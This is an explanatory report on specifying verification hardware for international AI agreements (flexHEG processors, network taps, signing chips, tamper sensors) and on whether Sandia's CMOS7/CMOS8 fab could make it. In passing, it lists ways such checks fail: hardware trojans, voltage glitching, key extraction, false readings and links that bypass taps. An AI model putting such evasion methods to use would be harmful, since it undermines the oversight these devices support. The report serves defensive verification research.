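# National laboratory chip fabrication as a source of AI verification hardware

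## Why an AI agreement might need chips from a government factory

Most of the world's chips come from commercial factories, but a few governments also run or accredit chip factories, or fabs, chiefly to supply electronics for weapons and spacecraft. The best documented is at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, where the United States makes chips for its nuclear weapons. These fabs might also make chips for verifying international agreements on AI. Some proposals for such agreements rely on small devices that would sit beside AI computers and report or limit what the computers do. Governments that distrust one another would have to accept the chips inside those devices. A government fab is one candidate to make them, though an unusual one, because its manufacturing process may be decades old and its usual customer is a weapons programme.

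### From design to finished chip

Engineers first describe a chip's circuit in a specialised computer language. Software turns the description into a layout, a set of drawings, one for each physical layer of the chip. A mask maker copies each drawing onto a glass plate, called a mask, that acts as a stencil for light. The fab coats a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with a light-sensitive film and shines ultraviolet light onto it through the first mask. A chemical bath then strips away the film in the pattern of the mask, and machines etch the bare areas, add material to them or fire atoms into them. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer until the wafer carries many copies of the circuit.

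Each copy of the chip on the wafer is called a die. Fine probes test the dies before a saw cuts them apart. The share that work is called the yield. Working dies go into packages, which are protective cases with metal contacts that connect the chip to a circuit board. Each packaged chip gets a final test before it ships.

Making chips at Sandia is slow. One type takes more than 600 processing steps over about 26 weeks, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. That chip is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), whose layout permanently fixes its function.

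Engineers group chip manufacturing processes into generations called process nodes, each named by a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A smaller number means denser and faster circuits. Sandia's production process is at 350 nm, which commercial makers of computer processors used in the mid-1990s. In 2020 GAO put the state of the art at 32 nm or below and gave Intel's 14 nm processors as an example. AI accelerators, the chips that do most AI computation, are now made on much finer processes. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 on a process of the 5 nm generation, and some newer accelerators use 3 nm.

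If node names were true dimensions, a 5 nm transistor would be 70 times shorter on each side than a 350 nm one, and 4,900 of them would fit in the area of a single 350 nm transistor. Node names stopped matching any measured length years ago, so the real ratio is lower, though probably still in the thousands. A 350 nm fab cannot make a competitive AI accelerator, but it might make a far simpler chip that sits beside one.

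### What an inspector cannot see

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will widely release a powerful new AI model until tests have measured how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of what states might want to check. The state whose computers are under inspection is the host, and the state that needs convincing is the inspecting party. In a mutual agreement, each state is both.

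The inspecting party can use satellite photographs to spot a large data centre by its size, heavy power lines and cooling equipment. But the rule concerns models, data and code, which can't be seen from outside, so the building looks much the same whether its accelerators are answering customers' questions or training a model that the host has promised not to train.

Inspectors can't rely on the host's records, because the host controls the software that writes them. They could verify more if they were allowed to read everything, but few hosts would agree to that, because the weights of a leading model (the numbers that training produces) are valuable secrets, and anyone who copies them has the model. A useful check must therefore be hard to fake and keep the host's secrets. It must also detect both false accounts of what the declared computers did and the use of undeclared computers.

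Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance with an AI agreement, each of which could in principle provide assurance on its own. One uses security features inside the accelerators. Two use separate equipment. Network taps intercept the data accelerators exchange and compare it with what the host says it was running, while analog sensors measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

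An agreement could start without special chips, because methods that depend on people need comparatively little preparation and states have used such methods before. But these methods work only if somebody talks or makes a mistake. Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a cheating state has and how loyal they are. The case for verification hardware is strongest against a state that can keep its staff quiet.

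Separate devices have a practical advantage over features inside the accelerator because engineers could design them for security from the start and fit some versions to existing machines. Proposed devices include a small co-processor that measures and signs what an accelerator does, an interlock that can also block it, and a tamper sensor that detects someone opening the case.

### The problem of origin

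Because a verification chip has access to the traffic inside a data centre, the host has to consider that it might leak model weights to the other side, or shut the data centre down on receiving a coded signal. The inspecting party worries that the chip has a hidden mode in which it reports compliance whatever the computers are doing.

Inspecting the finished chip does little to settle either fear. The circuit lies under layers of metal, and a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change to it, may involve very few transistors and stay dormant through every ordinary test. The designer, mask maker, fab and packaging plant are often separate firms in different countries, which increases the number of parties that could have tampered with the chip. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside AI chips, and specify that network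 taps should be "mutually vetted".

So each side asks who built the device. Buying it on the open market doesn't make it neutral, because every commercial fab is on some government's territory and has owners and staff whom a government could pressure. The United States already has this concern about its own weapons. Earlier GAO work found that foreign suppliers could give adversaries more chances to corrupt technology or introduce malicious code. A foreign government has the same reason to worry about an American device.

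### Why governments keep old fabs

The same fear of sabotage is one reason the United States has kept a fab that no commercial firm would want. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US warheads, needs chips in quantities far too small to interest a commercial maker. It also needs them to be radiation-hardened, meaning they keep working under radiation that would upset or destroy ordinary chips. GAO found no commercial demand for chips hardened to the level a nuclear weapon requires. Meanwhile, much commercial production has moved to Asia, and foreign buyers have acquired some of the American producers that remained.

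Nuclear weapons' long service life is another reason to make their chips in a government factory. A warhead stays in the stockpile for decades, while consumer electronics change every few years. In September 2019 NNSA told Congress that commercially made electrical components for two weapon programmes would not meet its reliability standards over the next 20 to 30 years, and the programmes slipped by about 20 months. Those components were not chips from Sandia. Sandia's manufacturing process is old, but its representatives told GAO that smaller nodes are harder to produce and that nobody had proved them at the radiation levels in question.

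Verification devices fit this pattern only in part. Like weapons chips, they would have little commercial market and would be worth sabotaging. But a device in a data centre does not need to survive a nuclear burst, and it may need to last only as long as the accelerator beside it, which its owner is likely to replace within several years. The number of devices could also be far larger than a weapons programme orders. A government fab mainly offers control over who touches the chip and a willingness to take on work that a commercial fab would turn away.

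### Two meanings of "trusted"

Officials call such fabs trusted because of this control. In Sandia Lab News' *Pioneering trusted microelectronics for national security*, the laboratory's director, Laura McGill, describes its MESA complex as the country's only source of "trusted strategic rad-hardened microelectronics". "Trusted" here means that the US government trusts the product, because it has vetted the staff, guards the premises and has approved the suppliers. The US Defense Department gives a similar status to outside companies and laboratories that it has accredited for sensitive chip work.

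A treaty partner means something different by "trust." It wants its own evidence that the chip matches the agreed design and contains nothing more. The secrecy that leads the owner to trust a weapons fab gives the partner a reason to doubt it. American security clearances, for example, do not reassure Beijing, which would see staff loyal to Washington working where its own inspectors cannot go.

China would worry about false reports if chips from Sandia were used in American data centres it was inspecting, and about espionage and sabotage if they were used in its own. Washington would have the same worries about chips from a Chinese government fab. These fabs already have the trust of their own governments, but an agreement would need the other government to trust them too.

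### Demand as of December 2026

No AI agreement in force appears to require this kind of hardware. The United States and China have held a series of talks, but in 2026 these produced only some channels for discussion and one broad understanding about weapons.

Earlier talks that year between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping on guardrails for AI ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official Chinese list of results, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes these commitments but nothing on inspection or verification hardware. The White House called the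 planned talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised a meeting by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Associated Press account, published by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs in the summit, though some analysts thought the working-level contacts worth having.

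US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later announced that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik International, a Russian state outlet. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out. Even if the agreement were binding, verification devices could do little to check compliance. A device on an accelerator might show that a particular model ran, but not that an officer had weighed the output before giving an order. Such hardware would be much better suited to verifying limits on training large models,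 but the two governments have announced no such limits.

Bessent also said that China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, while it tries to build up its own chip industry. A device for a US-China agreement would therefore probably have to work with Chinese accelerators as well as American ones, which favours a separate attachment over a feature built into one company's products.

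The technology is also at an early stage. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the tools they described had yet to be built or stress-tested, and that designing and making network taps, or finding suitable existing ones, was still an open problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026) still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need more research and testing, and it discusses how the two countries might pursue research that both could trust. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that if the United States ever took direct control of developing AI that matches humans across the board, the project should have a branch for verification technology, including controls built into chips. It is unclear whether any government fab has made even a prototype verification device.

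Baker and colleagues give a reason to plan the supply of chips before a treaty exists. They note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to fairly quick international cooperation, and they expect that it will be possible to evade hardware checks until much more research is done. A government that began designing a chip after such a shock would wait months for the wafers alone. Starting early risks waste, since a device designed before anyone has agreed on the rules may measure the wrong thing. Early work on parts that many different rules would need is easier to defend than early mass production.

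### The order of the decisions

A planner would first have to settle what the device must do, because a sensor that detects an opened case needs very different circuitry from a processor that checks network traffic. The next step is to choose a factory. Sandia is the best-documented candidate, and the alternatives are other government-owned or accredited fabs. If the design doesn't fit the chosen fab's old process, the planner must either simplify the device or look for a finer node. Once the design fits, the other government still has to accept it, and may want to examine the layout, watch production or take samples apart. These checks use up chips and time, so the planner has to account for them before estimating how many parts the fab could deliver and by when. Cost comes last because it depends on the number of parts and on the money spent before the first usable one exists.

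## Specifying the co-processor, interlock or tamper sensor

Proposals for verification devices mostly describe what the devices should achieve. A chip factory needs more exact requirements: how much data the chip must handle each second, how much logic and memory it needs, which secrets it must hold and how long it must last. These requirements vary widely between devices. A device that encrypts everything one AI accelerator sends to its neighbours may have to handle 900 gigabytes a second, while a sensor that detects an opened case might handle 64 kilobytes a second.

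Most published detail comes from two lines of work. One puts a trusted processor beside each accelerator and seals both in a protected case. The other leaves the accelerators unchanged and records the traffic entering and leaving the data centre. A signing chip and a tamper sensor are simpler, and each could be used in either design or on its own.

### A guarded processor beside each accelerator

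The sealed design is called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) divides it into a secure enclosure, a secure processor, an interlock, a mechanism that disables the accelerator after tampering, and a process for updating the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the fullest engineering account and calls the secure processor a "guarantee processor".

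Suppose a host has promised not to train any model with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The processor beside each accelerator counts that accelerator's operations. When the accelerator sends data to another, its processor attaches a log of every accelerator that contributed to the data and how many operations each had performed. The receiving processor merges this log with its own and keeps the higher figure for each accelerator.

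A single running total would double-count operations. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A would add the returned total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator gives the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million accelerators needs about 30 megabytes. When training ends, the processor can sign a statement that the total stayed below the limit, without revealing the total or anything about the model.

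The count is accurate only if the accelerator reports its own work accurately. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that the guarantee processor repeat a random sample of the calculations. Ideally, it would match the computing power of one of the 192 computing blocks in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, though they think less could work. The older H100 performs about 2 quadrillion simple 8-bit operations a second. Even if a Blackwell were no faster, each block would perform about 10 trillion a second, so matching one would take a powerful processor.

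The interlock sits on the accelerator's data path, so the processor can read the traffic directly. How fast it must run depends on its position. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators over Nvidia's NVLink connections, and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock in the network card. The card handles up to 100 gigabytes a second, and a third party could replace it. An interlock there would miss traffic that stays on NVLink, although it might fill the gap by reading the accelerator's memory.

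The interlock can also encrypt traffic so that only approved accelerators can read it, which limits how many can work together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. This is equivalent to about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network, 3% for NVLink and 11% for memory. The processor can stop forbidden work by blocking the traffic or restricting the accelerator's power.

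The enclosure protects all these parts, but it must let heat out. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or coolant has to pass through the wall without leaving an opening for a probe. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to fit to existing equipment than a smaller one, but technicians would have to open it more often. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use data from the training of Meta's Llama 3 to estimate about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 accelerator-hours. If every failure needed a repair, technicians would open a rack of 72 accelerators about every 29 days and a server of eight about every 260 days. A case around a single accelerator could stay shut for more than five years.

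After a breach, a separate mechanism can destroy the accelerator. Capacitors could send a surge of voltage through it, or a reactive material on its surface could burn it. Designers could also spread antifuses, tiny switches that a high voltage closes permanently, throughout the accelerator, but this requires changing its design. Under an agreement that only requires checks of past conduct, destruction could be unnecessary if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find.

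Rules will change, so the processor must accept new firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. It should accept an update only when enough authorised parties, such as three of five governments, have signed it. It must also reject old versions, which may have known flaws. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the processor could block the accelerator if it goes without an update for about three months. That requires a clock that the host cannot reset. It also lets the signers shut down a data centre by withholding updates, so the paper suggests a permanent fallback version with minimal rules. However, nobody could repair a security flaw in the fallback without the host's cooperation.

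In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought a state probably could, though they could not estimate the cost per device. A flexHEG agreement between major powers would therefore still need inspections.

### Recording traffic and checking samples later

The main alternative is to record what passes through the data centre's cables. The fullest version is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that cites work from June 2026.

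A customer's question to a chatbot enters through a cable fitted with a network tap, which copies the traffic, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets, which is a short fingerprint, here 32 bytes long. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspecting party, while the host keeps the original data. This commits the host to that data, because it cannot later produce different data with the same hash. A glass splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends out, so the host can confirm that the tap sends only hashes.

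Later, the inspecting party picks some hashes at random. Inside its own data centre, the host feeds the matching data into a sealed group of computers, along with records of the model, the software and the number of requests the accelerator processed together. These computers hash the data again to confirm the match, then rerun the declared work to check whether it gives the same output and follows the agreement's rules. The host, the inspecting party and a third party each supply a set of computers, and no result leaves unless all three sets agree.

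Sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspecting party checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Checking 300 records gives a 95% chance of detecting a 1% rate of false records, and the same chance of detecting a 0.1% rate requires checking about 3,000. The required sample size does not grow with the size of the data centre. The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it.

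Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate the traffic from a site where 100,000 accelerators answer customers' questions. They assume that each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and that each token leaves in its own 200-byte message. The site would send 200 million messages, or 40 gigabytes, a second, enough to fill more than three links of 100 gigabits a second. With one hash per message, the inspecting party would store 200 petabytes of hashes a year, and the host would store 1,260 petabytes of original data. These are deliberate upper bounds. One hash per 100 messages would cut the hashes to 2 petabytes a year, and would also prevent the inspecting party from identifying short messages by hashing likely words and looking for a match.

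According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the easiest place for a tap is the edge of the site, because traffic converges there on a few fibre-optic cables and small delays do little harm. Taps deeper inside could capture what accelerators exchange during training, but they would have to handle far higher data rates. Copper cables within racks are harder still to tap, because a tap cannot simply split an electrical signal as it can light. Tapping them would require modified switches or signal-boosting chips from the manufacturers of those parts.

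In this arrangement, the trusted parts only hash, compare and control what information leaves, while ordinary accelerators rerun the heavy calculations. A compromised accelerator might copy the host's claimed output instead of calculating it, so the trusted part sends it only the inputs. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, a research prototype whose trusted gate checks another processor's work before releasing the results. The gate's design takes only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

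*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes a related design in which an interlock records commitments to encrypted traffic. The host must then show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. The better the prediction, the less data from hidden work the output could contain.

The scheme fails if data can bypass the tap, so guards and sensors must watch the building for hidden links. A tap also produces evidence only after the fact and cannot stop forbidden work. In the discussion of the draft's online version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that a government could build data centres without the inspecting party knowing. The author agreed that this problem was very important but treated it as outside the design's scope.

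### A signing chip for firmware and usage

A simpler device would attest to a server's firmware and usage by signing statements about them with a secret key. At start-up it would hash the firmware and compare the result with the approved version's hash. It would then record figures such as running time and power use, and sign a summary at regular intervals. Many computers already contain a similar part, the trusted platform module. Petrie and Aarne identify a standard plug-in module as a convenient place for such a device. The module manages a server, and operators can replace it without changing the main circuit board.

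The chip signs whatever readings it receives. The management module is not on the main data path, so a host that controls the surrounding wiring could feed it false readings. An attacker can also make a firmware signature check pass wrongly by disturbing the chip's supply voltage at the moment of the check. A signing chip is therefore best suited to modest claims that other measurements could contradict, such as total running time.

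Attackers could also target the chip's signing key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access could extract keys stored on an accelerator. They propose identifying accelerators by hardware fingerprints instead, and their method recognised individual accelerators with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Fingerprints can help show which accelerator is present, but a chip that signs statements still needs a protected key.

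### A tamper sensor that erases keys

A tamper sensor can protect the key by monitoring a fine conductor that winds through the enclosure's walls. Drilling or cutting changes the conductor's resistance or capacitance. Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, abnormal voltages and rapid temperature changes. When a reading leaves its normal range, the circuit erases the key, so the device can no longer sign anything.

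Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024 to keep keys in protected registers (small memory circuits), with a battery to preserve them when outside power fails. Another method derives the key from the electrical properties of the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure destroys the key. This needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne note that generating the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. A device using this method would therefore still need active sensors.

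Inspectors also need to know when a breach has happened. Each device could regularly send a signed message reporting no breach, and inspectors would examine any device that stopped sending them. False alarms would be disruptive, and an attacker who could trigger the sensors remotely might disable a whole data centre. Petrie and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the tamper circuit entirely separate from the guarantee processor.

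### The requirements in numbers

The table gives a first specification for each device. The small trusted gate from the traffic-recording design has its own row because its requirements differ so much from the tap's. Figures marked "est." are based on the assumptions below the table, and the others come from the published designs.

| Device | Position | Data rate | Logic and working memory | Non-volatile storage | Cryptography | Service life |
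|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG processor and interlock | Each accelerator, or each server's network card | 100 GB/s at the network card; 900 GB/s on NVLink; 3 TB/s at memory | 10 trillion operations/s for rechecking (est.); 4 million gates for encryption (est.); 30 MB log; 1 MB buffer (est.) | 78 GB (est.) | Encryption at full data rate; quantum-resistant signatures; random numbers | 5 years (est.) |
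| Network tap | Site boundary, or the edge of a group of racks | 12.5 GB/s per link; 40 GB/s for a site with 100,000 accelerators | 9 hash engines per link in each direction (est.); 125 MB buffer (est.); 40 MB connection table (est.) | Under 1 MB (est.) | Hashing at full data rate; signatures on batches of hashes | 5 years (est.) |
| Trusted gate for samples | One per party in each sealed evaluation area | 5 MB/s (est.) | 100,000 gates; 128 KB (est.) | Under 1 MB (est.) | Hashing; signatures | 5 years (est.) |
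| Signing chip | Each server or accelerator | 6.4 MB/s at start-up, then 1 KB/s (est.) | 250,000 gates; 128 KB (est.) | 4 KB protected; 512 KB for its program (est.) | Hashing; quantum-resistant signatures; random numbers | 5 years (est.) |
| Tamper sensor with key erasure | Each enclosure, around an accelerator, server or rack | 64 KB/s (est.) | 30,000 gates; 1 KB (est.) | 32 KB event log (est.); the key stays in battery-backed registers | A shared-key code on status messages | 5 years, including 1 without outside power (est.) |

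Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, which suggests that accelerators stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a newer generation launches. The service life allows a margin beyond that.

The storage figure for the flexHEG device assumes 90 days of logs at 10 kilobytes a second, a rate Petrie and Aarne give as a rough estimate. The encryption figure assumes an interlock in the network card with seven engines in each direction. Each engine handles 16 bytes per cycle at 1 gigahertz and contains 300,000 gates, the basic switching circuits of a chip. The buffer holds ten microseconds of traffic.

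The tap's hash engines use SHA-3, which processes 1,088 bits in 24 rounds. At one round per cycle and 250 megahertz, each engine handles about 11 gigabits per second, so a 100-gigabit-per-second link needs nine. The buffer holds ten milliseconds of traffic so that the tap can release packets on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder to hide messages in the packets' timing. The connection table allows 200 bytes for each of 200,000 simultaneous connections.

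The workload estimate for the gate assumes an audit of 3,000 hashes, each covering 100 messages of 200 bytes. A chip hashing 5 megabytes a second could process the resulting 60 megabytes in 12 seconds. The estimate of the gate's logic covers hashing, comparison and signing, but not the reruns, which other machines would do.

The signing chip has ten seconds at start-up to hash 64 megabytes of firmware. Its gate count allows for a simple processor with separate circuits for hashing and signatures. Its protected storage holds the chip's own key, hashes of ten approvers' public keys, a version counter and the hash of the latest log entry. The log can be kept in ordinary memory outside the chip, because each entry contains the hash of the previous one and any later change would cause a hash mismatch. One 4-kilobyte entry an hour would fill about 175 megabytes in five years.

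The tamper sensor reads 32 channels a thousand times a second, at two bytes per reading. If it draws ten microamperes, it uses about 0.09 ampere-hours in a year without outside power, and a common coin cell holds about 0.2 ampere-hours.

Several of these estimates could be off by a factor of two or three, but the devices differ by much more. A single tapped link carries roughly 2,000 times as much data as the signing chip handles at peak load.

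### How long development might take

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues aimed for a flexHEG that factories could make at scale within two to four years. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as the target for deployment, so that the devices could go into the large data centres then being planned. But they expected a retrofit or firmware version to take two to four years if it proved easy to integrate, which points to 2027 to 2029. A tamper-evident enclosure alone might take one to three years.

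A version built into accelerators would take longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, counted from when the accelerator maker begins work.

Petrie and Aarne also estimate the labour for each part of a retrofit. Designing the guarantee processor as a reusable circuit would take 10 to 40 person-years, and adapting an enclosure would take 2 to 10. Including the software for describing and checking workloads, the total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. The total could exceed 90 because they set no upper limit for the most sophisticated checks.

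The estimates for network taps are shorter but cover less. In April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They described the proposal as conceptual and said it still needed testing. The same month, Cankaya estimated in a note on network taps that tapping copper cables would take a year or more of lead time before manufacturing could begin. The later system draft sets deployment within weeks or months as a design requirement, not a forecast.

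None of these estimates covers a new chip from a government factory, which would add the time to adapt the design to that factory's process, make the wafers and test the parts.

### The dispute over new silicon

Petrie and Aarne think building the trusted processor into the accelerator gives the best protection. Signals that stay inside one chip are hard to alter. Accelerators are also harder to divert before the processor is added, because the factory makes both from the same masks. But this route depends on the accelerator's maker and does nothing for accelerators already in use. Outsiders would also struggle to audit one part of a secret design.

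In 2024, Petrie and colleagues preferred a separate chip, partly because outsiders could audit it more easily and the same design could serve different accelerators. They acknowledged that a smuggler might obtain accelerators before the chip was attached. One remedy is to pair each accelerator with its own chip and prevent it from running without that chip. The maker would probably have to change the accelerator or its firmware to do this, which would lose some of the independence that made a separate chip attractive. By 2025, Petrie and Aarne were recommending that outside developers start with the network card and move the circuits elsewhere later if necessary.

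Cankaya would avoid new silicon almost entirely, arguing that new chips take too long and that rival states are unlikely ever to trust the same complex processor. According to the draft, three decades of work on nuclear verification failed to produce mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal ASICs. The proposed system instead uses commercial parts and redundant checks. The small processors that control the reruns are a possible exception, since they might need custom field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic engineers configure after manufacture. FPGAs make sabotage harder, because a factory cannot know in advance what circuit the buyer will load.

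Governments would still need trusted factories. Cankaya's threat model treats any digital chip as untrusted unless the party relying on it made and assembled it domestically. Applied strictly, that rule excludes many commercial parts, so each government would need its own source of simple chips, although its rival would no longer have to trust that source too.

The better choice depends largely on what an agreement must do. If the parties want to prevent forbidden training runs, they need an interlock, because recording the traffic is not enough. If discovering violations later is enough, and the host will accept guards and sensors throughout the site, commercial taps at the boundary seem to be the faster option. Taps are less convincing inside the racks, where copper cables would make the parties dependent on chip vendors again. No one has yet shown that either design can withstand a determined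 state at full scale.

### Functions for a small, slow chip

Many of these functions do not need a fast processor. The table below marks those that would fit on a chip with no more than 300,000 gates, 128 kilobytes of working memory and a data rate of 10 megabytes a second. It does not show whether an old manufacturing process could produce such a chip.

| Function | Small, slow chip? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
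| Detect tampering and erase keys | Yes | Sensor readings need only 64 KB/s |
| Trigger the accelerator's disablement | Yes | It sends one signal, and other parts supply the energy |
| Check signatures, versions and dates on updates | Yes | Updates are rare, and each check can take seconds |
| Hold keys and sign statements | Yes | Statements are short and infrequent |
| Hash firmware and usage logs | Yes | The start-up check needs 6.4 MB/s |
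| Hash sampled traffic, compare results and control their release | Yes | An audit can wait |
| Set up keys for encrypted links | Partly | A faster chip must encrypt the traffic |
| Permit or block an accelerator | Partly | It can switch the power but needs a faster chip to read the traffic |
| Count operations across a large cluster | Partly | One accelerator's count is tiny, but the full log takes 30 MB |
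| Hash or encrypt live traffic | No | One link carries 12.5 GB/s |
| Rerun an accelerator's calculations | No | This takes trillions of operations a second |

Splitting a function between two chips can weaken it. If a fast commercial chip reads the traffic and misreports it, the slow chip will sign a false statement with a genuine key. The same problem arises with usage figures that the slow chip signs but does not measure. Tamper sensing is the function best suited to a small, slow chip, because the chip can measure the enclosure directly and erase the key without relying on a faster processor.

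## Assessing Sandia's chip factory

Tamper sensors, signing chips and small trusted gates need little speed or memory, so an old government fab might be able to make them. Sandia is the natural place to start because its staff design, make, package and test chips on one secure site, the Microsystems Engineering, Science and Applications (MESA) complex in Albuquerque. But MESA's most critical machines are old and often out of service, and the complex has almost no room for more.

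### Two fabs on one site

MESA covers about 400,000 square feet and contains two fabs, which together had about 375 pieces of production equipment in 2020, according to GAO. The Silicon Fabrication Facility, or SiFab, opened in 1988 and reached the end of its 25-year design life in 2013. Engineers designed it for research and later modified it for production, according to the *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which supports the Department of Energy's budget request. The SiFab makes all the radiation-hardened ASICs now used in US nuclear weapons. These chips help control arming, fuzing and firing.

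The Micro Fabrication Facility, or MicroFab, dates from 2006. It works mainly with compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements. Gallium arsenide, for example, carries fast signals well and can emit light. The MicroFab's products for weapons include single transistors and small circuits that handle electronic signals and power. A verification chip needs tens or hundreds of thousands of logic gates, so only the SiFab could make one.

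Some of Sandia's existing chip designs are close to those needed for verification. *Sandia National Laboratories Microelectronics Overview* (Sanchez and Molley, 2016), a slide presentation by two Sandia staff, lists secure microcontrollers, tamper-resistant circuits and circuits that read sensors among the laboratory's custom chips. A signing chip is essentially a secure microcontroller, and a tamper sensor needs a circuit to read it. The list does not show which of these chips reached production. It also omits mask-making, so a planner would have to ask who makes the masks.

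Sandia also has two ways to make chips in small numbers, either of which would suit a prototype. Several designs can share one wafer, which spreads the cost of the masks. Alternatively, engineers can start from ViArray, a product with blocks of logic gates already laid out. They determine what the chip does by choosing where to place the vias, the vertical connections between layers of wiring. Only the masks for the vias need to change from one design to the next.

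### Why CMOS7 resists radiation

The SiFab's 350 nm production process is called CMOS7. CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) is the standard technology for digital chips. It pairs two opposite types of transistor so that little current flows except when they switch. Unlike most commercial processes, CMOS7 uses wafers with a layer of insulator just beneath the surface.

In an ordinary chip, the transistors lie at the top of a thick slab of silicon. Radiation passing through the slab knocks electrons loose, and electric fields around the transistors collect the freed charge. The resulting pulse of current can change a stored 0 to a 1. A nuclear explosion can cause such pulses all over the chip at once.

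Radiation can also cause a more destructive fault called latch-up. Neighbouring regions of the slab form an unintended switch between the power supply and ground. Once a pulse turns it on, the switch stays on until the power is cut, and the current may burn out the chip.

In a silicon-on-insulator wafer, each transistor sits in a thin island of silicon with glass beneath and around it, so charge released deeper in the wafer cannot easily reach the transistor. If an ordinary transistor collected charge from the top 2 micrometres of silicon and the island were only 0.2 micrometres thick, a particle travelling straight down would deliver about a tenth as much charge to the transistor on the island. The glass also breaks the path that latch-up requires.

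The insulator also causes problems. Radiation leaves positive charge trapped in the glass, and as this charge builds up, it can make a transistor leak current when it should be off. Sandia uses a "partially depleted" version, in which part of each island remains electrically neutral. This neutral region can amplify a pulse unless designers connect it to a fixed voltage. Sanchez and Molley describe CMOS7 as radiation-hardened "by process", meaning that its protection depends on how the fab makes the transistors and their insulating layers as well as on the wafer.

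The hardening would do no harm in a data centre, but it does nothing to offset the process's low density and speed.

### CMOS8 and programmable chips

CMOS8, the planned successor to the 350 nm CMOS7 process, is a 180 nm process. NNSA expects its chips to run twice as fast as CMOS7 chips. If every feature shrank in proportion to the node name, about 3.8 times as many transistors would fit in the same area (350²/180²). The actual gain depends on the layout rules, especially those for wiring.

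CMOS8 would also let Sandia make radiation-hardened FPGAs, which it cannot do with CMOS7. One standard chip could then serve many uses, which appeals to NNSA because designing a new ASIC for every weapon takes years. An FPGA would also suit a verification programme whose rules are still being negotiated, since the fab could start production before the parties had agreed on all of the chip's functions.

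However, the FPGA was far from ready when GAO last reported on its maturity, in 2020. Sandia rated it at technology readiness level 3 on a scale of 1 to 9, meaning laboratory experiments had shown the idea could work. For level 7, the Department of Energy requires a full-scale prototype demonstrated in a relevant operational environment. GAO gave no separate rating for the CMOS8 process, which Sandia was already developing in 2016.

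Sandia planned to start making FPGAs for a future weapon at the end of fiscal 2027 (September 2027). The plan set aside about $170 million for CMOS8 and the FPGA from fiscal 2020 onwards, including about $70 million for some 30 pieces of equipment and almost $90 million for development. Sandia warned that it could not shorten the schedule and would miss the date if any year's funding fell short.

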